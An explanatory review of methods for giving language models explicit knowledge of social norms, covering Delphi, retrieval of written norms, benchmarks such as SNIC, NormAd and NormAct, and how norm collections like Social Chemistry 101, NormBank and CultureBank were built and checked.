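# Giving language models explicit knowledge of social norms: retrieval, knowledge graphs, rules and explanatory documents

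## What is explicit social knowledge, and why look beyond curated examples?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Companies sell these models as assistants and, increasingly, as agents that act on a person's behalf. Assistants and agents constantly need to know social norms, such as how to word a condolence note, whether to call a client at eleven at night, or whether guests take their shoes off. Developers usually teach norms by example. They collect answers or judgements that people consider good and train the model to produce more like them, without writing down the norms behind them. The alternative is explicit social knowledge, where a person or another model writes down the norm itself, as a sentence, a rule in code, a database entry or a longer document with reasons, and the model works from that statement.

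### Norms and rules of thumb

A social norm is a group's shared expectation about what people do, or ought to do, in a given situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) adds that norms can have force without being officially written down, that they differ between cultures and can change, and that people maintain them by correcting, gossiping about or shunning those who break them.

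The "do" and the "ought" in that definition can differ. Psychologists call the first a descriptive norm and the second an injunctive norm. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) showed the difference in a hospital's parking garage. The researchers tucked a handbill under the windscreen wiper of every car and watched what returning visitors did with it. They had strewn the garage with litter for some visitors, while for others it was clean. Americans widely disapprove of littering, so the injunctive norm was the same in both cases. Yet 41% of drivers threw the handbill on the ground in the littered garage, compared with 11% in the clean one. When an accomplice first dropped a handbill in plain view, which drew the visitor's attention to the floor, the gap grew to 54% against 6%. Both "people drop litter here" and "people should not drop litter here" were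 true of that garage. Models are trained on text that contains both kinds of statement, and anyone who writes a norm down for a model has to decide which kind they mean.

Norms are also partly arbitrary. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) cites survey data on sharecropping in more than 300 Indian villages. Within a village, almost everyone split the harvest on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages, even where soil, rainfall and the size of holdings were similar. A newcomer couldn't work out the local share from general good sense, and would have to be told it or learn it by watching others.

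Much of the research on language models expresses each norm as a rule of thumb, one plain sentence that joins a judgement to an action. The standard example, from *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), is "It is rude to run a blender at 5am." Several rules often apply to one situation, and they may conflict. *Social Chemistry 101* lists four for punching a friend who stole from you: it is unacceptable to injure a person, people should not steal, it is bad to betray a friend, and it is OK to want revenge. Two of these concern the friend's conduct rather than the puncher's. A set of rules of thumb therefore gives a model the relevant considerations, but the model still has to weigh them.

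### Knowledge in the weights, knowledge in the input

A norm can influence a language model's answer through the model's weights or through the text in its input. The weights are the numbers, hundreds of billions of them in a large model, that turn an input into an output. Training sets them, and as *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) explains, they stay fixed once training ends, so a model does not keep learning in ordinary use. The input text changes from one request to the next, and it includes the instructions, the conversation so far and any document that someone has pasted in.

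Researchers only partly understand how weights hold knowledge. According to *From Parameters to Answers* (2026), one line of work treats feed-forward layers as an associative memory and has produced methods that find and rewrite a single stored association. That work does not explain how a question leads to the stored association. There is also some doubt about whether the knowledge is located in those layers. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) reports that removing most of the feed-forward neurons in the layers examined did not change the model's predictions much. In any case, the weights do not contain the model's rule about blenders as a sentence that someone could read.

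Anyone can read the text in a model's input, but the model may not use it. Augenstein describes studies in which models ignored supplied text that conflicted with what they had learned in training. Supplied text shifted a model's answers most easily for facts that never change. It shifted them least easily for facts that change over time or depend on one's viewpoint, as norms often do, even though these most need updating. These studies tested factual questions, and the problem is milder in realistic conditions. Outright conflicts were rare in documents that a search system actually retrieves, and larger models on average made better use of the text they received.

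### Delphi, or teaching norms by example

Demonstration fine-tuning means training an existing model further on curated examples of the desired answers or actions. The best-known case for social norms is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021 alongside a paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* Delphi is now dated, and its base model, with 11 billion weights, was small by current standards, but it remains useful because its makers documented both the method and its failures.

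They began by compiling the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly by educated white crowdworkers in the United States. Each training example pairs a situation with a judgement: "helping a friend spread fake news" goes with "it's bad". *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique that appeared within weeks, gives the method in symbols. The data are pairs (s₁, j₁), (s₂, j₂) and so on, where s is a situation and j a person's written response to it, and training presumably adjusts the weights to make the sum

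Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

as large as possible, so that the human judgement becomes the likely continuation of the situation. No rule appears anywhere in that sum.

Most of the raw material for training Delphi came from rules of thumb, but the finished system had no list of them to consult. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, explain how the rules became training examples. The rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" became a statement for Delphi to agree with, and its reversal, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", became one to reject.

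On situations from the Norm Bank that it had not seen, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time, while GPT-4, given no examples, matched them 79.5% of the time. The comparison favors Delphi because the test items came from the same source as its training data. GPT-3, an older model, rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when given examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Delphi handled some changes of context well. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

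The public quickly found flaws in Delphi. The Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as fine and spending $15 billion as wasteful, and that visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from it. Within days, the website carried a disclaimer.

Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, later measured some of this themselves. They combined 38 statements of human rights with 213 social identities to make about 8,000 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them overall, but about 6% of those about identities defined by wealth or class. Its knowledge of other cultures was patchy. It correctly treated a kiss on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam, but it called eating with the left hand normal in India, where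 many people find it offensive. The critics had predicted such failures in 2021, arguing that a model fitted to p(j | s) can at best mimic the population that supplied the judgements.

Jiang and colleagues started from examples for three reasons. Rules can conflict, as "it is wrong to lie" does with "it is wrong to hurt your loved ones" when someone lies to spare a relative's feelings. Early AI systems built on hand-written logic could not handle the variety of real cases. Whoever picks the rules also imposes their own values. In 2025 the team did not retract these arguments, but it concluded that examples alone pass on the crowd's prejudices, and that a moral reasoning system also needs stated principles so that examples and principles can correct each other. They took this idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that ethical theory must work from both particular cases and general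 principles.

### Reasons to state the norm

Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. For example, the judgement that running a blender at 5am is rude fits a norm about noise while others sleep, a norm about kitchen appliances, and a norm about being up at five. Further examples rule out the less plausible norms, but the model's judgement of a case unlike anything in its training set still depends on which pattern it happened to learn. A sentence explaining that the noise disturbs sleeping neighbours identifies the intended norm directly.

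Experiments support this, though they tested facts rather than norms. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave a Gemini model invented information either by fine-tuning on it or by placing it in the input. In one test, the information described fictional celebrities, always with the name before the description. Asked to go from description to name, the model scored near zero after fine-tuning but was nearly perfect with the same sentences in its input. The advantage was smaller on other tests, and almost vanished for categories about which the data gave a single fact. Fine-tuning also did as well, and sometimes better, once the researchers had a model write out the implications of the data and added those to the training set. This suggests that a model's weights can hold knowledge well if the training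 text spells enough of it out. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports compatible results from experiments with artificial languages, where fine-tuning beat examples in the input whenever the test came from the same language as the training data. Training by example thus works well on cases similar to the training data, and Delphi's 92.8% fits that pattern.

A more practical reason to write norms down outside the model is that they vary and change. Han, Yeom and Kim (2026), in *IREA*, argue that ethical standards are too diverse and too dependent on context for a model to absorb them fully into its weights, and that frequent retraining to keep up with them is inefficient and may damage the model's general abilities. To lower the rate at which Delphi rejected rights from 1.3% to 0.7%, for example, its team gathered about 78,000 queries from the public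 demo, had at least three people check each one, and trained an improved model on the result. Augenstein notes that editing the weights directly, which looks like less work, can change knowledge that nobody meant to alter and erase rarer facts. With a written store, people can make the correction by changing a sentence.

A person can also see what a written norm says. Jiang and colleagues built a second version of Delphi that combines its learned judgements with ten moral principles, such as "do not kill", in a graph that marks where they contradict one another. The system then looks for the verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on deliberately provocative questions and fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones, so the change made little overall difference to accuracy. Its advantage is that a reader can trace a bad verdict to the principle or learned judgement behind it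 and fix the error there. Written norms can also be wrong or biased, but their errors are easier to find.

### Do models know the norms already?

One objection is that this work is unnecessary, because large models have already learned the norms from their training text. The best evidence for this is *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025). It combined 37 behaviours with 15 settings to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus, and 555 Americans each rated a sample of them for appropriateness from 0 to 9. Four models, none of which had been given a list of American norms, then estimated the average rating for each scenario. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings were, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did better than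 at least 96% of participants.

The comparison was somewhat uneven because the models were asked to predict the group's average, while the participants gave their own views. A person who honestly doesn't mind belching on a bus therefore counts as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that such ratings mostly report a perceived shared standard, which seems fair for many of the scenarios but doubtful for some. The models also tended to err in the same direction. GPT-4.5 predicted an average rating of 2.7 for reading in church, but people's average was 6.4, probably because they thought of hymnals and scripture. Still, these problems don't easily account for the central result. A strong model will often learn little from a list of rules of thumb about everyday norms in the United States.

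The reply is much weaker outside the United States, according to evidence from some of the same researchers. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real ratings did. The models were also poor at predicting which societies approve of a behaviour more than others, and their correlations with the survey, averaged over scenarios, ranged from 0.23 to 0.33. They did fairly well on kissing and flirting but badly on talking and reading a newspaper. Prompts in the local language helped a little, but no model reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either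 English or Arabic.

Eriksson and colleagues cannot tell whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts fail to bring it out. If the models lack it, someone has to supply it; otherwise, better prompts might be enough. *NormGym* (2026), which places an AI newcomer in a simulated community with its own unwritten rules, bears on the first possibility. Strong models largely followed the community's norms once these were stated, but struggled to infer them from how members behaved and what they punished. The simulation is simple, with fixed norms and scripted members, but it suggests that models have more trouble working out norms than obeying them.

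### Where a norm can enter

A household assistant whose owner wants a smoothie before dawn can receive the blender rule through its input. In a technique called retrieval, software searches a store of written norms for those that fit the request and adds them to the text the model reads. Alternatively, a second model can write a suitable norm when the request arrives. Neither method changes the assistant's weights, so the rule has an effect only while it remains in the input.

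The rule can also be used to check the output. The assistant drafts a plan, and a separate program or model compares it with the rule before anything switches on. Anagnou and Salge mention one such design, in which a second language model reviews an agent's responses against social expectations. This kind of check can stop a bad action even if the assistant doesn't understand the norm at all.

Social knowledge can also enter a model through the training signal. Han and colleagues point to work that turns ethical principles or human values into rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and receives a score. The developers can read the rule, but the trained model retains only its effects, much as Delphi retained only the effects of its rules of thumb.

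Lastly, developers can put a norm into a model's weights as stated knowledge by training the model on ordinary prose that explains the rule and the reasons for it. They hope the model will later recall and apply the norm without a reminder in the input. The direct evidence for this approach concerns norms for an AI's own conduct, taken from a model specification, which is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. That evidence does not show whether the same training would teach a model social norms such as the table manners of ninety societies.

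## Does a model do better when it is simply told the right norm?

Retrieval systems and norm-writing models find a norm and pass it to the model that answers. This is worthwhile only if the right norm improves that model's answers, so that is the first thing to test. Researchers give the model the reference norm, which the test's authors count as right for the case, and compare its scores with and without it. If the norm makes no difference, a better way of finding norms can't help. If the norm raises the score, the higher score is roughly the most that a system that has to find the norm could reach, because such a system will sometimes return the wrong norm or none.

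### Which mug does Jordan want?

*Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiment of this kind. Its test set, SNIC (Situated Norms in Context), contains short scenes in which someone makes an ambiguous request and a social norm determines which object the speaker means.

In one scene, Jordan is cooking in a kitchen and asks Taylor for the mug. Taylor is standing next to a calculator, a clean mug, two dirty mugs, a pen and a notebook. The word "mug" narrows the six objects to three, and the norm that people should cook with clean tools rules out the two dirty mugs, so the expected answer is the clean one. If Jordan were washing up, the norm that people should clean dirty items would make a dirty mug the expected answer.

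SNIC has nine categories. Seven are each based on a single norm: serve with clean items, clean the dirty ones, cook with clean tools, don't serve with decorative items, don't clean something that a person is using, and deal with hazards first (which has two categories, one for cleaning tasks and one general). The other two cover conflicts that arise in tidying: hazards such as broken glass come before dirty items, and in a library dirty items on the floor come before books.

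The researchers wrote 120 scenes by hand and asked 210 people which object or objects the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the expected object won or tied the vote. A program then varied the objects and settings to make 9,000 scenes, 1,000 for each category, but no human readers checked this expanded set.

Twelve models, from small open ones to GPT-4.1, answered with the description alone, with the description and its restatement in formal logic, and with both of these plus the list of norms. They averaged about 44% without the norms, whether or not they had the logic, and 70.5% with them. GPT-4.1 rose from 59.6% to 99.6%, GPT-4o-mini from 51.4% to 93.6%, and Qwen-2.5 14B, an open model, from 45.1% to 80.4%.

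Two small models gained little or nothing overall. Llama-3 3B scored 33.7% on the plain description and 12.0% once the logic was added. Adding the norms as well raised its score to 26.6%, which reversed only part of the drop. Phi-4 3.8B ended at 54.4%, about where it had started. Both models might have done better with the plain description and the norms alone, but Abrams and colleagues did not test that.

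### What the SNIC gain measures

The score of 99.6% is less surprising than it looks because the researchers showed the models the same nine norms they had used to set the right answers. A model with the list in its input has to match "cooking" to the rule about cooking and pick the clean object. The list also specifies which norm takes priority when norms conflict. SNIC shows that most models can apply a short list of relevant rules to a simple scene. Every method of supplying norms depends on that ability, which some very small models lack. But SNIC provides little evidence of how a model would handle a real collection, which may hold many thousands of norms, nearly all of them irrelevant to the case at hand.

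The unaided score is also hard to interpret because people didn't agree much on the answers. In the 51 scenes kept after the vote, participants chose only the expected object in half of the 460 responses, with a range of 31% to 65% across categories. In many other responses they chose the expected object along with something else, but in the library conflict 29% of responses left it out.

Eleven of the models, given plain descriptions of the same 51 scenes, scored between 39% and 69%. The comparison with people is loose because people could tick several objects, but the scores are close enough to cast doubt on the conclusion that models don't know these norms. Some of the answers marked wrong were probably reasonable readings of an unclear request, and the list then showed the models which reading the test's authors intended.

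Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, object more generally to tests with fixed answers, because these can leave out conditions that affect the right choice. They compared models' free-form advice with that of guest panels on a Danish radio programme, using 3,023 dilemmas sent in by listeners. The average dilemma had nearly seven recommended courses of action, which suggests that personal dilemmas rarely have one best answer, though a simple request, such as one for a mug, may.

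### From a country to an exact rule

In *NormAd*, Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) varied how much of the norm a model received. They took etiquette norms for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource, and had GPT-4 turn them into about 2,600 short stories. The model being tested has to say whether a character's action is acceptable, answering yes, no or neither.

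In one story, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed it. At the first level, the model receives only the country, Egypt. At the second, it also receives an abstract value, respect and appreciation for the host's effort. At the third, it receives the rule of thumb that a guest should leave a little food on the plate. The model can reach the answer "no" from this rule by reading carefully, but given only the country and the value, it needs prior knowledge of how Egyptian guests show appreciation.

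Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, repeated the test with much newer models on a corrected version of the stories.

| Who answered | Country only | Country and value | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of 2024 (Rao and colleagues) | 51–56% | 59–63% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (Singh and colleagues) | 55.9% | 62.6% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Singh and colleagues) | 65.3% | 71.5% | 92.8% |
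| People (Rao and colleagues) | not tested | 91.6% | 95.6% |

The human figures come from a few graduate students, who judged 480 stories when given the rule but only 36 when given the value and country. GPT-4 wrote the stories, which may have helped it reach 87.6%.

Models in the table score about 30 points higher with the exact rule than with only the country, and the country-only scores rose little in two years. Singh and colleagues show that these comparisons are misleading, because some of the answers depend on a rule that a model given only the country doesn't see. To make a story whose answer is "neither", Rao and colleagues paired it with an irrelevant rule from a different group of cultures. In one such story, a guest greets her host and thanks her before leaving, and the rule is about dressing neatly. A reader who sees the rule can tell that it doesn't apply, but a reader who sees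 only "Peru" has no reason to answer "neither", because the guest has been polite. Stories like this make up 30.5% of the set, so a model given only the country could judge every other story correctly and still score only 69.5%.

Gemini 3.8 Flash got none of these questions right when it was told only the country. On the stories to which a norm does apply, its published scores work out to about 94% correct with only the country and 97% with the rule. The figures for GPT-5.6 Luna are 80% and 97%. So nearly all of Gemini's apparent gain from the rule, and about two thirds of GPT-5.6 Luna's, comes from questions the models could not fairly be expected to answer without the rule.

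So a strong model that is told the country can already judge a good deal of foreign etiquette. This seems to conflict with the finding by Eriksson and colleagues that current models predict differences between societies poorly. One likely reason is that the models may have been trained on the Cultural Atlas, a public website that describes each country's best-known customs. Norms that guidebooks don't cover are harder for models to judge.

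The audit also found a problem that persisted in small models even when they were given the exact rule. Singh and colleagues asked separately whether a rule applied to a story and whether the character had followed it. Five small open models were on average 38 percentage points more likely to call a relevant rule irrelevant when the character had broken it. Neither of the two frontier models showed this problem when given the rule.

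### Not knowing, not noticing and not acting

A model may break a norm because it lacks knowledge of the norm, or because it has that knowledge but doesn't recognise that the norm applies. It may also recognise that the norm applies and break it anyway, because it can't work out how to comply or because it prioritises its task. If a model scores higher after researchers state the norm, they can't tell from the score alone which of these failures they fixed.

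*NormGym* isolates the effect of not knowing a norm by using simulated communities with invented norms, such as leaving by a particular door or queuing in a zigzag, which no model could have learned in training. After 200 steps of learning in a community, GPT-5.6 Sol completed its task without a violation in 44.0% of trials. When it was told the norm, it did so in 90.7%. A scripted planner given the same norm did so in 100%, so most of the model's shortfall came from not knowing the norm, and the last nine points came from failing to act on a norm in its input.

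The results are different for familiar norms. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) gave five older models short stories about everyday norms, such as not littering and keeping one's place in a queue. When asked to name the norm, the models were right more than 96% of the time. But the question also told them that there was a norm to look for, a hint they would not get in ordinary use.

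*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) removed that hint. It gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro first-person views of 550 simulated scenes, each with an errand that the model could complete with or without breaking a norm. When the instructions did not mention norms, the models completed 67.4% of the errands but followed the norm in only 24.7% of trials. A general reminder, such as to follow traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%. For example, no model put a mop back after use without a cue, but when told that people return used items to their places, the models put it back half the time.

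Models as capable as these surely know that people put mops away. The general reminder contained no rule, so it must have helped by prompting the models to apply what they already knew. A further test with Gemini 3 Pro supports this. Describing the relevant facts of the scene, such as that people were already standing in a line, raised compliance from 21.6% to 67.1%, almost as high as the 70.4% reached with the exact rule. However, some of these descriptions nearly stated the norm. For example, the one for private rooms included an instruction to consider whether to enter.

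In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) found a similar effect in conversation, though not for every model. They wrote 38 group chats whose members follow an unstated local norm, such as answering bad news with a practical next step instead of sympathy. The model had to write the next message. Telling the model only that a repeated local pattern or norm might be relevant raised Claude Fable 5's score from 47.4% to 81.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 36.8% to 84.2%. GPT-5.5 barely changed, and Mistral Medium 3.1 fell by 10.5 points. The set is small, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded the answers, so its own result deserves some caution. A one-line reminder is still worth trying before building a norm collection, because it may supply much of the benefit when a strong model's only problem is that it fails to detect the norm.

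Telling a model the norm reduces failures to recognise it more than failures to act on it. With the exact rule in the input, the models in NormAct still broke it in more than a third of trials, and they both kept the norm and finished the errand in only 50.6%. Zhao and colleagues had another model label the cause of each failure. Failures to recognise the norm fell from 47.3% of trials with no cue to 12.5% with the exact rule. Failures in which the model gave up the norm for the errand, or the errand for the norm, rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. These labels are rough. A reviewer who could see them agreed with 97 of the 120 checked.

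Results for single tasks show the same trade-off without relying on the labels. In one task, a lost agent has to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation. Stating the rule raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials that met both the rule and the goal fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. In another, the agent has to cross a road. Explicitly telling it to use the crosswalk raised compliance only from 37.3% to 38.7%. The models may have had trouble planning the route, which restating the norm would not fix.

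Norms can also conflict. Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *EGONORMIA*, asked models to choose the most appropriate next action in first-person videos where, for example, keeping a safe distance conflicts with helping a companion stuck in mud. The best model tested, now an old one, scored 54%, while people scored 92%. The researchers traced more than 70% of the errors they examined to faulty reasoning about norms and fewer than 25% to misreading the scene. Better models made a larger share of their errors by giving the wrong norm priority. Telling such a model each relevant norm separately would not solve that problem.

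Habits from training also compete with norms. In the simulated group chats of *SCENE* (2026), models complied 99.3% of the time when the local norm favoured informal address, and much less often when it favoured formal address. The study attributes some failures to default assistant behaviour overriding the local norm. The models had to infer these norms from the chat, so stating them might have helped. SNIC is an easy setting in which to follow a norm, because the model only has to name an object and has no errand to complete or habitual style to give up.

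## How are collections of norms built, and what do they leave out?

In most of the experiments above, the researchers already had the right norm and put it into the model's input. A working assistant needs someone to have written the norm down before the request arrives. Researchers have built norm collections with 20,000 to nearly 300,000 entries. How much of everyday life these collections cover depends on their sources, which have mostly been American crowdworkers, public websites and language models.

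### Rules that people write

Social Chemistry 101, the source of the blender rule, has 292,000 rules of thumb. Forbes and colleagues took 104,000 one-line situations from two Reddit forums about confessions and personal conflicts, the Dear Abby advice column and a set of short everyday stories. Workers wrote one to five rules for each situation, as if explaining good behaviour to a five-year-old. In one situation, someone wants to withdraw a friend's wedding invitation because the friend has been criticising the marriage. One rule is that withdrawing an invitation is tacky, and another is that it is reasonable once the friendship is over.

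Each rule had to make sense on its own and apply beyond the situation that inspired it. The instructions gave "It is rude not to share your mac'n'cheese with your younger brother" as an example of a rule that was too specific. This makes the rules reusable, but it also removes many of the conditions under which they hold. Workers added some context through 12 kinds of labels, such as legality, cultural pressure and how many people would probably agree. The agreement label is a worker's guess rather than a poll result. When 50 workers labelled the same 400 rules, women and people in more urban areas guessed slightly higher agreement than others.

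Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NormBank*, reversed the procedure to keep the conditions. They started with a setting and a behaviour and asked workers to describe when people would find that behaviour expected, okay or unexpected. Workers could specify a person's role, attributes such as age, what else the person is doing, and features of the surroundings such as the country or time of day. In a café, for example, drinking coffee is normal for a customer but not for a barista on shift. NormBank has 155,000 norms, with an average of 2.6 conditions each.

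Conditions can combine in ways that separate rules miss. It is usually okay for a waiter to drink soda, and okay for people to drink soda while working, but not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working. A model given only the first two rules could reasonably conclude that the third case is okay too.

Detail like NormBank's is hard to get right. When other people judged a sample of the finished situations, they marked only 55% as correct, even though the workers who built the collection had passed a qualification test, received long written feedback on practice entries and earned a median of $30 an hour. GPT-3 had also saved the workers some effort by suggesting the roles and many of the behaviours. Ziems and colleagues attribute the disagreements to differences in what people know and believe. For example, one worker marked honouring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at Cambodian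 New Year, while another, who probably didn't know the tradition, marked it as unexpected. All the workers lived in the United States, so the collection's norms for other countries depend on what people in the United States know about them.

### Norms taken from websites and conversations

Wikipedia covers far more countries than a group of American workers can. In *No Culture Left Behind*, Fung, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used it to build CultureAtlas. They downloaded pages on topics such as dining etiquette, dating and holidays for every country, followed links up to two steps away, and added translated pages from the local-language Wikipedias. A language model then selected sentences about general practices rather than single events. It kept 127,000 of the 907,000 sentences, and about 21,000 of those relate to breaking a norm.

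One entry describes a New Year custom in southern China, where married people give red envelopes to unmarried people, mostly children. The researchers had a language model tag each entry with any region, ethnicity, religion, age, gender, marital status or occupation it mentions. The region tag matters here because the custom differs between Guangdong and Beijing, and a tag for China alone would hide that.

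Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) built *CultureBank* from social media because encyclopedias miss a lot of ordinary behaviour. They collected 720,000 English comments on TikTok posts with hashtags for culture shock and cultural difference. A language model converted the relevant comments into records of who does what in which setting. Software then grouped similar records and discarded groups of fewer than five, and a second model summarised each remaining group as one entry. This produced about 12,000 entries, and a similar process added 11,000 from Reddit.

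According to one CultureBank entry, Norwegians, particularly in the north, eat sweets only on Saturdays. Its agreement level is 0.8, meaning that about 80% of the comments in the group supported the claim. The entry that tipping is uncommon in Australia has a level of 0.5, so only about half the comments supported it, which is useful information that a flat rule would leave out. But the level reflects only the people who commented on such posts, some of whom may have been visitors, so it may not match opinion in Australia.

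Many CultureBank entries are also not norms in the sense of things people ought to do. One lists the languages Rwandans speak. Only 13% of the TikTok entries and 6% of the Reddit entries fall under social norms and etiquette, although other topics, such as food, also include some norms. A system that treats every entry as a rule would confuse what people do with what they approve of, as if it had concluded from the dirty parking garage that people approve of littering.

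In *NORMSAGE*, Fung, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2022) extracted norms from conversations, where people follow or break norms but don't usually state them. They gave GPT-3 five lines of dialogue at a time and asked which norms applied. The dialogue came from television shows, documentaries, negotiations, and Chinese phone calls and messages. This produced 20,500 norms, of which only 1,250 are specific to a culture.

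One norm, that polite hosts in India always offer guests food and drink even if the guests decline, comes from *Outsourced*, a story about an American salesman sent to India. A norm about Pakistani couples not meeting before their wedding comes from *Citizen Khan*, about a Pakistani family in Britain. Television writers choose customs that will entertain an audience, so the customs in their shows are a poor sample.

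In a test of the cultural norms, people who knew both cultures saw pairs of contrasting norms with the cultures' names hidden and matched each norm to its culture. They were right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But people can match a stereotype to a culture as easily as a true norm, so this is weaker evidence that the norms are true than it seems.

### How a language model writes and checks a norm

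A language model can also write norms without source text. In *Multi-Cultural Norm Base*, Pham, Qu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 in a five-step process to produce 155,929 norms for six cultures: American, British, Canadian, Chinese, Indian and Afghan.

The first is to describe a situation by choosing a value for each of ten social factors. The factors are the culture, the kind of exchange, the topic, the place, the level of formality, and the speakers' ages, genders, relationship, closeness and relative power. For example, a student in India might make a formal online request to a professor about school life.

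Next, the researchers remove combinations that would hardly ever occur, such as a student and a professor making small talk in a police station. To do this, they trained a small classifier on 6,433 situations labelled by people and many more labelled by GPT-3.5. The classifier keeps a situation only if it gives at least a 99.5% probability that the situation is realistic. Thirty handwritten rules remove more of the unrealistic combinations.

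GPT-3.5 then receives the description and writes the norms that apply, following a template such as "in this culture, it is good to do this action in this situation". On average, about five norms per situation remained in the final collection.

Software then removes near-duplicates. It converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the lists within each culture. If two norms have a similarity above 0.95, where 1 means identical, it deletes one of them.

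Finally, the researchers ask GPT-3.5 whether each remaining norm is correct for that culture, and keep the norm if the model gives "Yes" a probability of at least 0.85. No person checks the individual norms before they enter the collection.

The ten factors make the norms look more precise than they are. Pham and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 often ignored some of the factors and wrote norms that were too general. A norm stored for a student addressing a professor may therefore apply to almost anyone, and readers can't tell this from its description. The factors also limit what the collection can include. The kinds of exchange are greetings, requests, apologies, persuasion and criticism, so a rule about blenders or taking off one's shoes has no obvious place.

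*Scalable Frame-based Construction of Sociocultural NormBases for Socially-Aware Dialogues* (2024) describes ChineseNormBase, for which GPT-3.5 was used to extract 140,669 norms from 6,433 real and synthetic Chinese dialogues, each accompanied by six social factors. These factors matter because the appropriate behavior can depend on them. In the paper's example, a person arranging a meeting can text a colleague in an informal setting but should ask a secretary or scheduler in a formal one. The synthetic dialogues can cover situations for which no recordings exist, but a language model wrote them, so its assumptions affect both the dialogues and the norms extracted from them.

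### Cost and human checking

| Collection | Entries | Who or what wrote them | Places covered | Conditions stored | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | 292,000 | US crowdworkers | Mainly North America | Few, mostly in the sentence | Vetted writers and spot checks |
| NormBank | 155,000 | US crowdworkers, with GPT-3 suggestions | 160 countries, described from the US | Setting, role, attributes, surroundings, other behaviour | 55% of sampled situations correct |
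| CultureAtlas | 127,000 | Wikipedia editors; a model selected the sentences | 193 countries | Region, ethnicity, religion and personal details, for some entries | 93% of a very small sample passed |
| CultureBank | 23,000 | TikTok and Reddit users; models summarised them | Many national and other groups | Group, setting, people involved, agreement, dates | About 85% of sampled entries meaningful |
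| NormSage | 20,500 | GPT-3, from dialogue | Mostly no named culture | In the sentence, with the source dialogue | Correctness 4.6 out of 5 |
| Multi-Cultural Norm Base | 156,000 | GPT-3.5, from social factors | 6 cultures | Ten social factors | Correctness 3.8 out of 5 |
| ChineseNormBase | 141,000 | GPT-3.5, from dialogue and social factors | China | Six social factors | Correctness about 4.1 out of 5 |

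Automatic methods are much cheaper. NormSage took 8.6 seconds per dialogue, which its team estimated was more than ten times faster than human work, and cost six cents per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) at 2022 prices. CultureBank needed more computing, since extracting the TikTok records took four days on 32 graphics processors. Pham and colleagues could add a seventh culture by changing one value in their descriptions, whereas NormBank would need a new group of writers.

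The saving comes largely from skipping human review. Raters for Multi-Cultural Norm Base saw 200 norms per culture, less than 1% of the collection. For CultureAtlas, five judges familiar with places such as the United States, China, Korea and India checked ten samples from each processing step, so their checks reveal almost nothing about the entries for Bhutan or Botswana. The CultureBank team considered the truth of a claim too hard to establish. They instead checked whether people could trace the claim online and whether it was informative, and a false but popular belief could pass both tests.

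The human ratings aren't comparable across collections either, because each team used its own raters and samples. Even within Multi-Cultural Norm Base, the British norms scored 3.16 for correctness, while those of the other five cultures scored between 3.84 and 4.05. GPT-3.5 is unlikely to be so much more accurate about Afghan customs than British ones. Each culture had its own raters, so the British raters may have been stricter.

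A more basic weakness of automatic checks is that if GPT-3.5 has learned a false custom, it may well write the custom down and then confirm it. In the NormSage experiments, GPT-3 judged 100 norms that it had written, half of them wrong, and was right 81% of the time. A different model, 16 times smaller, was right 82% of the time and was clearly better at ranking correct norms above incorrect ones. The researchers suspect that GPT-3 tended to accept the norms because it had written them. People are still needed when the judge is a stronger model, since GPT-4 gave ChineseNormBase higher scores than Chinese university students did on all five criteria, including correctness and relevance.

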